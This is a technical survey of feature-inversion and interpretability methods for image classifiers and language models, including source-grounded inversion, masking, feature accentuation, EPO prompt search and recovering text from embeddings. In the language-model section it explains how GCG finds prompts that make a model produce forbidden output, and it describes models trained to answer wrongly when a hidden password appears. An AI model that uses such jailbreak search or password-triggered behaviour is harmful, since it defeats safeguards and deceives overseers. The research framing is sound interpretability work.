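- The vector–Jacobian product (VJP) is Jᵀq. It takes a list q with one weight for each later activation and returns the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the earlier activations. Backpropagation is a chain of VJPs.

A VJP carries information from later layers to earlier ones, but it doesn't undo the computation. If u = 2h and h is 3, then u is 6. The VJP multiplies 6 by 2 and returns 12, whereas an inverse would divide by 2 and return 3. Shu's method addresses this with two corrections fitted in advance on calibration images, usually 4,096 photographs.

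The network is first divided into blocks. For every calibration image and every block, the method computes the backward signal

R = Jᵀu / C,

where C is the number of channels in u. The true h is known for these images, so ordinary regression can find the matrix G that best predicts h from R:

G = E[hRᵀ] (E[RRᵀ] + λI)⁻¹.

The averages are over the calibration images, I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the inverse stable. G is a Wiener filter, computed directly from the formula without gradient descent. For images, Shu first applies a Fourier transform across positions and fits a separate matrix for each frequency, so G can mix channels but not frequencies.

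All images share the same G, although J differs between them. The second correction therefore tests the first estimate, h⁰ = GR, against the source image's own J. A JVP predicts what h⁰ would produce in the later layer, and a VJP sends the mismatch back:

c = Jᵀ(u − Jh⁰).

A second regression finds the matrix D that best predicts the remaining error, h − h⁰, from c:

D = E[(h − h⁰)cᵀ] (E[ccᵀ] + λI)⁻¹.

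The corrected estimate is h⁰ + Dc.

In a small example, one earlier activation feeds one later activation, multiplied by a gain that depends on the image. With two calibration images and λ = 0, the regressions give G = 5/17 and D = 0.625.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier activation h, to be recovered | 17 | 17 |
| Gain J | 1 | 2 |
| Later activation u | 17 | 34 |
| Backward signal R = Ju | 17 | 68 |
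| First estimate h⁰ = GR | 5 | 20 |
| Forward prediction Jh⁰ | 5 | 40 |
| Mismatch sent back, c | 12 | −12 |
| Corrected estimate h⁰ + Dc | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The first estimate is far too low for image A because the same G is used for both gains. The second correction reduces that error from 12 to 4.5 but raises the error for image B from 3 to 4.5. The total squared error still falls from 153 to 40.5. Shu also found improvement on average but not in every block.

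With G and D fitted for each block, inverting a feature takes a single backward pass:

1. Run the source image through the target model.
2. In the chosen layer, keep the activations of the selected channels and positions and set the rest to zero. Call the result y.
3. Compute the backward signal R = Jᵀy / C for the preceding block. In the chosen layer, C counts only the selected channels.
4. Make the first estimate, y⁰ = GR.
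5. Correct it to y⁰ + DJᵀ(y − Jy⁰).
6. Use the corrected estimate as the new y and return to step 3, until y is an image.

Here the method uses only the derivatives of the intermediate layers' true activations as answers, never the activations themselves. The same G and D work for any image, channel or position, but a retrained network needs new ones.

Shu compared the results with the source images using the cosine similarity of their pixels. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the uncorrected backward signal scored 0.0002. A single matrix fitted from the chosen layer straight to the pixels scored 0.07, the block-by-block method with G alone scored 0.90, and the full method scored 0.94. The second correction helped most in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, where it raised the score from 0.31 to 0.70. With only 512 calibration images, that score was 0.13 instead of 0.70. The matrices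 take up about 0.9 GB for ResNet18 and 27 GB for ResNet50.

### How it compares with an iterative search

Shu compared the method with an iterative search on 16 images, using the last block of ResNet18. The search ran for 2,000 steps from each of three random starts. Its images matched the activations well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958, but images from different starts had an average pixel similarity of only 0.10 to one another and 0.035 to the source image. The new method's images had a pixel similarity of 0.939 to the source. Once calibrated, the new method took 0.14 seconds per image, while the search took 24.4 seconds.

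The search results support Shu's argument that matching activations isn't enough to determine an image. The pixel scores don't show that the new method is more accurate, and Shu doesn't claim they do. The search used only one layer's activations, while the new method also used derivatives computed at the source image.

The new method does worse by the original standard of feature inversion, which is how closely an image reproduces the original activations. For a larger set of images, Shu ran the method's results back through the networks. The cosine similarity between their activations and the originals was about 0.65 for ResNet18 and 0.25 for ViT-B/32. Shu regards this as a consistency check, not a test of correctness, because the method estimates how the activations arose and doesn't look for an image that reproduces them. But this leaves the method without a simple measure of success,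 since Shu also rejects resemblance to the source as the standard, and nobody knows the right answer for a single channel.

### Does the source image leak into the answer?

A reconstruction that resembles the source image is impressive only if the information came from the selected activations. In Shu's method, some of it could come through the Jacobians, because they record which ReLUs were on at every position in every layer between the chosen one and the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that in one layer this on–off pattern alone was nearly enough to rebuild the photograph.

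Older methods had this problem too. DeconvNet sends a neuron's activation backward through the network to show what caused it, reusing the positions that won each max-pooling step in the forward pass. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this stored information fixed and visualised the most active neuron, a random one and a random mixture of all of them. The pictures barely differed, particularly in deep layers, and the same was true of plain backpropagation. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) concluded that DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation partially recover the image in a way unrelated to the network's decision. This weakens the support for Görgün and colleagues' relevance estimates, which they based on Guided Backpropagation.

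One of Shu's three controls sets the selected activations to zero, and the result is exactly zero. This rules out a fixed picture added to every answer, but it follows from the formulas, because G and D only multiply and never add a constant. The control can't detect whether the source image leaks into the result by determining which positions get through. Suppose three pixels each pass through their own ReLU, and the source image turns on the first and third. The Jacobian then keeps those two positions and blocks the second. Sending back (5, 5, 5) gives (5, 0, 5), and sending back (2, 2, 2) gives (2, 0, 2). The source image's pattern appears in both results, although neither list sent back contains it. Sending back zeros still gives zeros, so the control misses the leak.

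The swap control can detect such a stencil. Shu took the activations from one image and the Jacobians from another, and measured which of the two images the result resembled:

| Target model | Both from the same image | Swapped: similarity to the image that supplied the Jacobians | Swapped: similarity to the image that supplied the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
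| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

For ResNet18, swapping in activations from a completely different photograph gave a picture just as similar to the source image. The resemblance therefore comes almost entirely from the Jacobians and the calibrated matrices. Shu also gradually blended one image into another while keeping the activations of the first, and the result closely resembled the current blend at every stage. Swin-T, a transformer from the same family as SwinV2, shows the same pattern. In ViT-B/32 the activations matter much more, though the picture produced with swapped activations doesn't look much like either image.

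Shu instead interprets these results to mean that the source image selects one path back through the network and the activations modify what passes along it, so both are part of the definition of the inverse. This definition is consistent, but a user who sees a sharp bird in a ResNet18 picture will naturally take it as evidence that the chosen activations contain a sharp bird, and the swap shows that they may not.

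The remaining control compares pictures made from different channels of the same layer. Pictures for three channels had an average similarity to one another of 0.50 in ResNet18, 0.23 in ViT-B/32 and 0.10 in Swin-T, so the choice of channel affects the picture. But in ResNet50, pictures made from single channels had similarities of 0.60, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.92 to the source photograph, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for whole layers. A channel in the last block of ResNet50 has only 49 values, too few to specify a photograph in that much detail.

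The controls therefore rule out a fixed template but confirm the leak for ResNet18. If the source photograph shows a bird on a branch, the branch may appear in the picture even if the channel doesn't respond to it. Comparing two channels' pictures for the same photograph is probably safer than interpreting either picture alone, much as with FeatInv's paired images. Nobody has yet tested this with channels known to ignore part of a scene.

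### What the interventions add

Shu also tested whether the visualised channels affect the networks' decisions, using ResNet18, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/32 models trained to recognise bird species. For each of 16 correctly classified photographs per model, Shu ranked the channels by activation times gradient, an estimate of how much each one adds to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. Replacing the top channels with their average values reduced that lead more than replacing random channels did. This held for all 48 combinations of three models, four depths and four group sizes (1, 4, 8 and 16 channels).

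This test used activation times gradient to select channels, then changed them inside the network, so its results didn't depend on the inverse images. The 48 successes show that the ranking finds channels that matter. They are easy to mistake for a validation of the images, although Shu says explicitly that an inverse image isn't itself evidence of a cause.

In another experiment, Shu inverted each of the 49 patches in three layers of ViT-B/32. In layer 2, 42% of the picture's strength fell within the patch's own area. By layer 14 this had dropped to 7%, with the rest spread over the image. The method produced pictures for the layer 14 patches as readily as for patches in the other layers, but removing any one of the layer 14 patches had no effect on the classification, because at that point the classifier uses only a separate summary token.

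### Inverting a feature in GPT-2

The same formulas apply to text if the "pixels" are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's input. Shu tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with 16-token passages. Shu selected the output of the sixth layer's attention module at the last token as the feature to invert. The inverse is a list of 768 numbers for each token. Shu measured each token's share of the sum of the squares of all these numbers, but didn't turn them back into words.

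Each passage ended in one of 12 ambiguous words, such as "bank", and contained a few cue words that settled its meaning. On average, the cues received 35% of the total, compared with 16% for random sets of tokens in similar positions. The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 30. However, Shu chose the sixth layer because it gave the largest difference among six layers, and the interval doesn't account for that choice.

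The uncorrected backward signal already favoured cues over random tokens by 18 points. The measured improvement from the corrections was only about one point, which could easily be chance. The corrections did reduce the share of the ambiguous word itself, from 51% to 17%.

The corrections helped more in a test of grammar, which used sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are lost". The uncorrected signal put more weight on the misleading nearby noun ("cabinet") than on the verb that has to agree with the subject ("are"). The full method reversed this, but the first correction alone did even better.

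The corrections can also wrongly place signal on tokens that couldn't have influenced the feature. In GPT-2, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. When Shu inverted features at positions before the last token, however, about 43% of the corrected signal fell on later tokens. None of the uncorrected signal did. This can happen because the corrections work on frequencies across the whole passage. Shu therefore restricts the claims about meaning and grammar to the last token, which has no tokens after it. The corrections for image classifiers also work on frequencies and could spread a signal in the same way, but image classifiers have no token order that would reveal the error.

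As with images, when the activations came from one passage and the Jacobians from another, the inverse was closer to that of the passage that supplied the Jacobians (0.50) than to that of the passage that supplied the activations (0.19). The GPT-2 experiment shows that the method runs on a language model and can highlight relevant words, but it gives little reason to prefer the corrected signal for finding them.

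### Three questions about the same activations

| | Iterative search | Learned decoder | Source-grounded inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses from the source image | Activations of the chosen layer | Activations of the chosen layer | Selected activations, and derivatives at the source image |
| Other influences on the picture | Regulariser and starting noise | The decoder's training images and loss | Calibration images and the fitted matrices |
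| Question it answers | Which images would this layer hardly distinguish from the source? | What do images with these activations usually look like? | What do these activations become when sent back along this image's own computation? |

Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and positions of objects from the last layers of CaffeNet, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same layers were sharper but had the wrong colours and positions. Both results can be true. An image with the wrong colours can produce nearly the same activations as the original, which suggests that colour has little effect on them. A decoder trained on many photographs can still learn to recover the colour from the small differences that remain.

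A search, ideally run from several starting points, is therefore the better way to find out what the network ignores. A decoder is better for finding out what information is still present, if the test image is unusual enough to rule out a good guess. Source-grounded inversion can't yet show whether a layer has kept an object's colour, because in ResNet18 the resulting picture would probably have the right colour even if the activations had come from another photograph.

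## Tying an inversion to one class in one image

A photograph of a dog beside a cat gives a classifier evidence for two classes. Feature inversion can't show what raised the "cat" score, because its objective, ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖², compares the activations of a layer and has no class term. The target is the same for either class, so the search reconstructs whatever the layer has kept of both animals. Shu's source-grounded version produces one answer for the photograph, but someone still has to choose which channels to invert. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) mentions that a method insensitive to the class can't explain the network's decision, a criterion that plain inversion fails.

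### Choosing which parts of the photograph to keep

Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, proposed a method with two stages. The first is still an inversion of one layer, but it only considers images of the form

x̂(m) = m ⊙ x₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ p.

Here x₀ is the photograph and p is a background with little content, such as a blurred copy of the photograph. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pixel stays as it is, and where it is 0, the background replaces the pixel. The search now only selects which parts of the photograph to keep, rather than drawing an image, so it can't produce wrong colours or invented objects.

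The loss for this stage is

L₁(m) = ‖Φ(x̂(m)) − Φ(x₀)‖² + αA(m),

where A(m) is the area of the mask and α sets the price of keeping it large. The area term is essential, since a mask that keeps every pixel matches the activations perfectly. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, ran into this with a similar method: when they used only the losses that match activations and outputs, the mask kept nearly the whole image.

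A mask with a free value for every pixel would bring back the problem of static. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, warn that an unrestricted search for influential masks usually finds ones that trigger adversarial effects. Du and colleagues instead build the mask from the channels of an intermediate layer:

m = Σ_k w_k F_k(x₀).

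F_k(x₀) is the activation map of channel k, enlarged to the size of the image. The search adjusts only the weights w_k, so with 512 channels it adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 50,176 if it adjusted one for each pixel of a 224 × 224 image.

Grad-CAM, a popular way to highlight the pixels behind a class score, also adds up weighted channels, taking each weight from the average gradient in that channel (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). Du and colleagues find the weights by running masked images through the network, which is slower but tests the effect of the mask directly. With either method, if every channel responds equally to the dog and the cat, no set of weights will keep one and drop the other.

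To illustrate the first stage, suppose a photograph has three equal regions containing a dog, a cat and grass. The layer has one channel for each region, with activations of 3, 2 and 1, and covering a region sets its channel to 0. The area penalty is 2 per region.

| Regions kept | Mismatch in activations | Area penalty | L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat and grass | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 4 | 5 |
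| Dog only | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Cat only | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The best mask removes the grass and keeps both animals. A higher area penalty would eventually remove the cat, but only because its activation is weaker, so no setting would keep the cat and remove the dog.

### Adding the class

The second stage adjusts the mask with a loss that does contain the class:

L₂(m) = −S_c(x̂(m)) + λS_c(x̂(1 − m)) + βA(m).

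S_c is the network's output for class c. The first term rewards a mask that keeps what gives the class a high score. The second term swaps the kept and covered parts, and penalises any score the class still gets. In the example, let the "cat" score equal the cat channel's activation, with λ = 1 and a penalty of 1 per kept region. Keeping only the cat gives −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, keeping both animals gives 0, and keeping only the dog gives 3. For the "dog" score, the same calculation selects the dog.

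The second term matters when the evidence for a class appears more than once in an image. One of two cats might be enough for a high score, and the area penalty would then favour covering the other. EXP-CAM has no term for evidence left in the covered region, and in a photograph of several zucchini its mask kept only one. The classifier's confidence in "zucchini" still rose from 0.59 to 0.89. This shows that one zucchini was sufficient for the class, but it doesn't show that the network ignored the others.

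### Whether the masks land on the right object

Du and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks of the time. On ImageNet they measured localisation error, which is how often a box around the highlighted region overlaps too little with a hand-drawn box around the object. On PASCAL VOC07, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, they used the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map for a class falls inside an object of that class.

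Neither test isolates the effect of the class term. The direct evidence for that term is a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, in which the highlighted animal changes with the chosen class. Du and colleagues also tested the first stage alone on MSRA-B, a dataset for finding the main object in a photograph whatever its category. It did about as well as the leading methods designed for that task, without training on hand-drawn outlines. They say this stage isn't meant to find a particular target, because it uses only the first half of the network. The first stage is therefore good at removing backgrounds, but no test measures how much the second stage adds.

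Fong and colleagues' results for other methods on the 4,952 VOC07 test photographs are indirectly relevant. Excitation backpropagation traces a class score back towards the pixels, and its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". Photographs count as difficult if the object is small and at least one other kind of object is present.

| Method | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult | ResNet50, all | ResNet50, difficult |
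|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always point at the centre | 69.6% | 42.4% | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| DeconvNet | 67.5% | 44.2% | 68.6% | 44.7% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1% | 56.6% | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Contrastive version | 79.9% | 66.5% | 90.7% | 82.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 82.3% |
| Fong and colleagues' masks | 88.0% | 76.1% | 88.9% | 78.7% |

The contrast between classes adds 10 to 11 points on the difficult photographs, but much less overall. DeconvNet, which largely recovers the image whatever the class, does no better than pointing at the centre of the image. Du and colleagues' own scores can't be added to this table, because the two papers report different results even for pointing at the centre.

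### Later work on masks

Later papers have reused parts of guided feature inversion more than they have examined the method. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) describes it in one sentence as a way to identify each input feature's contribution. Neither Fong and colleagues nor Suhail and colleagues cite it, although both optimise masks and EXP-CAM also matches activations. Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared many masking methods and found that a fairly simple one, if well tuned, beat many more complex ones. Extra loss terms therefore need separate evidence that they help, which the class term lacks.

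Fong and colleagues object that the loss in an older masking method adds up a class score, an area and a smoothness penalty, which have no common unit, so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear. The same objection applies to this method. They instead fix the area, find the mask of that size with the highest class score, and repeat this for several sizes. Their explanation is the smallest mask that matches the score of the full photograph.

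EXP-CAM illustrates the objection. Suhail and colleagues ran it on several kinds of network, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, but they changed the loss weights from image to image. In their comparison with Grad-CAM, the weight on area ranged from 5.3 to 80, so the size of a mask depends as much on the setting as on the network. The method also matches the original computation only loosely. For one photograph of apples, the confidence in "granny smith" rose from 0.10 to 0.62 once the mask had removed most of the image, although one of the losses is meant to keep the probabilities unchanged.

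### Inverting only the channels that matter

A mask over pixels always returns pieces of the original photograph. Fong and colleagues also tried a mask over channels, which keeps the class but allows a new image. They worked with a layer of GoogLeNet that has 528 channels:

1. Record the layer's activations Φ(x₀) for the photograph.
2. Give each channel a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the whole channel by it.
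3. Run the rest of the network on the result, and search for the set of a channels that gives the highest score for the class.
4. Repeat this for different values of a, and take the smallest one that matches the original score.
5. Search for an image x that maximises (m ⊙ Φ(x₀)) · Φ(x), where m is the chosen channel mask.

In one example, 25 channels were enough. For the dog and cat, a mask chosen for "cat" would ideally change the target from (3, 2, 1) to (0, 2, 0), so the target would no longer lead the search to draw the dog. VITAL's relevance weighting has a similar purpose. However, a fur channel would remain, because it raises the "cat" score even where the fur belongs to the dog.

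Fong and colleagues compare this image with an inversion of all the channels, and interpret the difference as the features that matter for the class. Their evidence is a set of pictures, and they don't test whether these change correctly from class to class. Step 5 rewards strong activations in the chosen direction rather than an exact match, so it resembles activation maximisation and likewise depends on an image prior.

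### Feature accentuation

Hamblin, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from the photograph and exaggerate whatever a unit responds to in it. The unit can be a class, a neuron or any direction in a layer. They use the Fourier coordinates z from *Feature Visualization* and search for

z* = argmax E_τ[ a(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖Φ(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖ ].

The first term is the unit's activation, and the second is a feature inversion loss for a chosen layer, with the photograph as its source image. τ is a random crop with added noise, and each step averages over 16 samples of τ. The photograph gets the same crop as the new image, so the two stay aligned.

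The result depends heavily on which layer the penalty keeps close to the original. Penalising changes to the pixels leads to faint patterns all over the image. Hamblin and colleagues explain this with stripes. A dark strip of four pixels (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and a light one (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) are 0.4 apart, but a striped one (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) is only 0.28 from either, so a pixel penalty treats the stripes as a small change. An edge filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels gives 0 for both plain strips and 0.2 or −0.2 for the stripes. The early layers of a network contain many such filters, so a penalty there discourages faint patterns. With a penalty on a deep layer, new features appear across the whole image, because deep layers are insensitive to many visible changes.

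If the weight λ is too small, the result drifts towards an ordinary feature visualisation, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. Hamblin and colleagues tested 50 photographs on two networks and found that the useful range depends much more on the network than on the photograph, so one setting can work for many images. They also tried MACO with the magnitudes of the starting photograph, but the pictures were noisier and had less contrast.

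The method needs no image generator, so Hamblin and colleagues argue that the explanation comes only from the network under study. The network supplies the change, but the layout and most of the realism still come from the photograph.

To check that the network processes accentuated images as it does natural ones, they accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes towards their own class. They then correlated the activations at each layer with those of other photographs of the class. Ordinary feature visualisations had low correlations, while the accentuated images correlated with the photographs better than the photographs did with one another. This is partly because the penalty keeps the activations at an early layer close to those of a real photograph. An exaggerated example may also be closer to the average of its class than a typical member is, so a higher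 correlation doesn't mean that the image is more natural than a photograph.

They also tested whether the pictures help people guess which image patches activate a unit. For each of 50 units in InceptionV1, participants saw two patches, about equally similar to a target patch, and guessed which one activated the unit. The method is meant for targets like the ones used here, which activated the unit strongly but were unlike the photograph that activated it most.

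| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Photograph that activates the unit most | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated target | 58.4% | 22 |

Hamblin and colleagues report that people did better with accentuation than with the photographs (p = 0.021, about 98 people per group). The gain is small, given that guessing would score 50%, and for 17 units people did best with no explanation.

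Accentuation can reveal a difference in what two models respond to even when they predict responses to photographs about equally well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such models of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex, one based on a standard ResNet50 and the other on a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers accentuated photographs by measured amounts along each model's direction and showed them to the animal. The intended changes correlated with the actual firing at 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second animal, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, and the standard network's images hair and fur.

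### Where the evidence lies and what it is

Misclassified images show the difference between the two approaches. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail et al., 2025) includes a mask for a stinkhorn mushroom that a network had labelled "goldfish", and the mask covers parts of the background as well. It shows where to look, but not what resembled a goldfish. Guided feature inversion has the same limit as the other pixel masks. If it returns the cat's head, the network might be using the ears, the eyes or the texture of the fur. By contrast, when Hamblin and colleagues accentuated an image of a barber shop that a network had labelled "truck", a wrinkled curtain turned into the side of a truck.

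Accentuation has the opposite weakness, because it can add evidence that wasn't in the photograph. When Hamblin and colleagues pushed a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes it activated least, the image changed substantially. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly will hardly change, so the amount of change is a poor guide to how much of the feature the photograph contained.

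To fix this, they cover the accentuated image with an opacity mask from a separate attribution method such as Grad-CAM. They scale the mask against values from many photographs, because scaling each mask by its own maximum would make weak traces of "school bus" in the iguana image look as strong as a real bus. With a common scale, the mask can hide the whole image if the feature is absent.

A mask from guided feature inversion could also play this role. When a class is absent, covering or keeping a region should barely affect the class score, so the area penalty should shrink the mask to almost nothing. This depends on the network giving sensible scores to partly blurred photographs, although it was trained on whole ones.

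## Text inputs and language models

The searches described so far rely on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text doesn't allow such changes because a language model reads it as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A search can't move one per cent of the way from "dog" to "wolf", for example, because there is no token there.

### Why the image methods don't carry over

Gradient ascent can run on the tokens' embeddings, but it leads to points that aren't the embedding of any token. Suppose each embedding were a single number e, with token A at 0, B at 1 and C at 4, and a unit had the activation 4e − e². At A the gradient is 4, so a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves e to 0.4. The nearest token is still A, so rounding to it undoes the step. Without rounding, the search ends at 2, where the activation is 4, but the nearest token, B, has an activation of only 3.

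Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and rounding can lower the activation far more. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites an earlier attempt on BERT in which rounding could leave a low activation. The Gumbel-softmax, which DEXTER uses to pick words, had also failed when researchers used it to visualise BERT's own units, though it worked moderately well on smaller models.

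Very few sequences of tokens are sentences, so a search for high activation alone usually returns the text equivalent of static, a mixture of languages, punctuation and word fragments.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues built their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm for finding prompts that make a language model produce forbidden output. GCG uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at some position, swapping token a for token v should change the activation by about

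g · (e_v − e_a).

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is linear, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as a token swap. In the example with three tokens, the estimated gain is 4 for replacing A with B and 16 for replacing A with C, but the real gains are 3 and 0. GCG therefore runs the model on each candidate before accepting it.

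EPO adds a penalty on unlikely text. It searches for the prompt t that maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where f is the activation and H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens. Here p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A cross-entropy of 3.7, the average for 12-token pieces of ordinary text, corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40. The best λ differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

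1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy swap one token for one of these.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, to help the search escape from poor solutions.

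Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "Thedate*KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

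With λ = 0.1, the last prompt scores 9.34 and the first 6.99, so the search would keep the last, which is gibberish. With λ = 1, they score 2.00 and 3.86, so the search would keep the first, which is fluent.

The neuron also responds to "exmaple" and to doubled phrases such as "ie example", which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Few collections of text would contain enough of these odd phrases to show this. But the search is unreliable, since the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start. The description "example neuron" holds only for activations above about 5, since many unrelated prompts produce weaker ones.

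Much of EPO's advantage over real text comes from unnatural prompts. For this neuron, EPO prompts of ordinary fluency still beat the best of 500 million tokens of real text by 1 to 1.5 units. But when Thompson and colleagues tried random directions in seven layers and allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, scanning 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than EPO.

### Fluent text for a chosen feature

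Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared methods on 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and added two ways for EPO to change several tokens at once:

- EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o every 50 rounds to write variations on the current prompts.
- EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, along with a random selection of others. A language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text then rewrites the rest.

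EPO-Inpainting did best. It activated the feature more strongly than the top example from a text corpus for 96.9% of features, and more strongly than plain EPO for 60%. It beat GPT-4o for 98.6%, although GPT-4o was given the corpus examples and a description of the feature. One published description was misleading because the feature mostly responded to the number "1". The EPO methods found this, but GPT-4o followed the description.

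The fluency limit is loose. Graham and colleagues chose a cross-entropy of 9 to match the range of human-written text, but this means a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000. The gibberish in the last row of the table would meet the limit, though cross-entropies from different models aren't strictly comparable. Graham and colleagues conclude that combining fluency with strong activation is difficult with current methods.

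Swapping one token at a time also works poorly when several tokens must be correct before the output changes. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained a password, then used EPO to look for prompts that raised the probability of wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a longer one. Part of a password has no effect on the model, so a partial match can't guide the search.

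Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, question how well the gradient estimate ranks token swaps. Among the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest, the swaps that increased activation were spread almost evenly, although the very top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the large gains. ADAPT starts from prompts that the language model built from likely tokens, then alternates between swaps suggested by the gradient and by the model's own predictions. On 486 Gemma features, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% and than EPO for 78.6%.

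In the same test, GCG beat EPO for 63.2% of features, but in *ContextBench* EPO beat GCG for 92.4%. The results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, while most of GCG's texts fell outside the *ContextBench* limit.

Fluency may matter less than expected in making prompts interpretable. *ADAPT* had three raters, including one of its authors, judge how clearly prompts showed the pattern behind each of 60 features. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, while prompts with higher activations tended to be rated higher (correlation 0.645). But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and examples from a corpus, so this is weak evidence that anyone could discover the pattern from the prompts alone.

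### Training a model to write the text

A trained model can replace the search, as decoders did for images. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any given direction v in one layer of the original. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each text x by

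s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x)),

where h_t(x) is the original model's list of activations at token t. The direction can belong to a sparse feature, which makes the task activation maximisation, or it can be the activations from a real passage, which makes it inversion.

For activations from real passages, a single generated text reached an average similarity of 0.80, measured after subtracting the average activation from both the target and the generated text's activation. The best of 64 generated texts reached 0.87. An independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to the generated texts than to the original passages. The best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60, but the corpus was small. In a similar test, each doubling of the corpus size increased the similarity by about 0.025. If that trend continued, a corpus about 250 times larger would match a single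 generated text.

For sparse features outside the training set, eight generated texts activated 89% of the features, and for 30% they exceeded the highest activation in the corpus. Yet a language model wrote worse explanations of the features from these texts than from corpus text, so fluent text with a high activation is evidently not enough for a good explanation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also found the generated texts less varied, which may partly account for the worse explanations.

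### Recovering text from activations

Inversion can be tested more strictly for text than for images, because a recovered prompt either matches the original exactly or doesn't. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) set an early standard with Vec2Text, a method for recovering a passage from its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the whole passage, produced by a model built for tasks such as search. In Vec2Text, a trained network called the inverter produces a first guess at the passage. The embedding model then embeds this guess, and a second network, the corrector, uses the guess, its embedding and the target embedding to produce a better one. In the best setting, repeating the correction recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

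Vec2Text shows that recovery often works, but not that it must. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the information is there to recover. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, models like GPT-2 in which later tokens can't affect earlier ones. It makes four assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
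- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. ReLU fails this condition because it has a corner at zero, but the smoother functions in most language models meet it.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, which means the map from prompts to these activations is injective.

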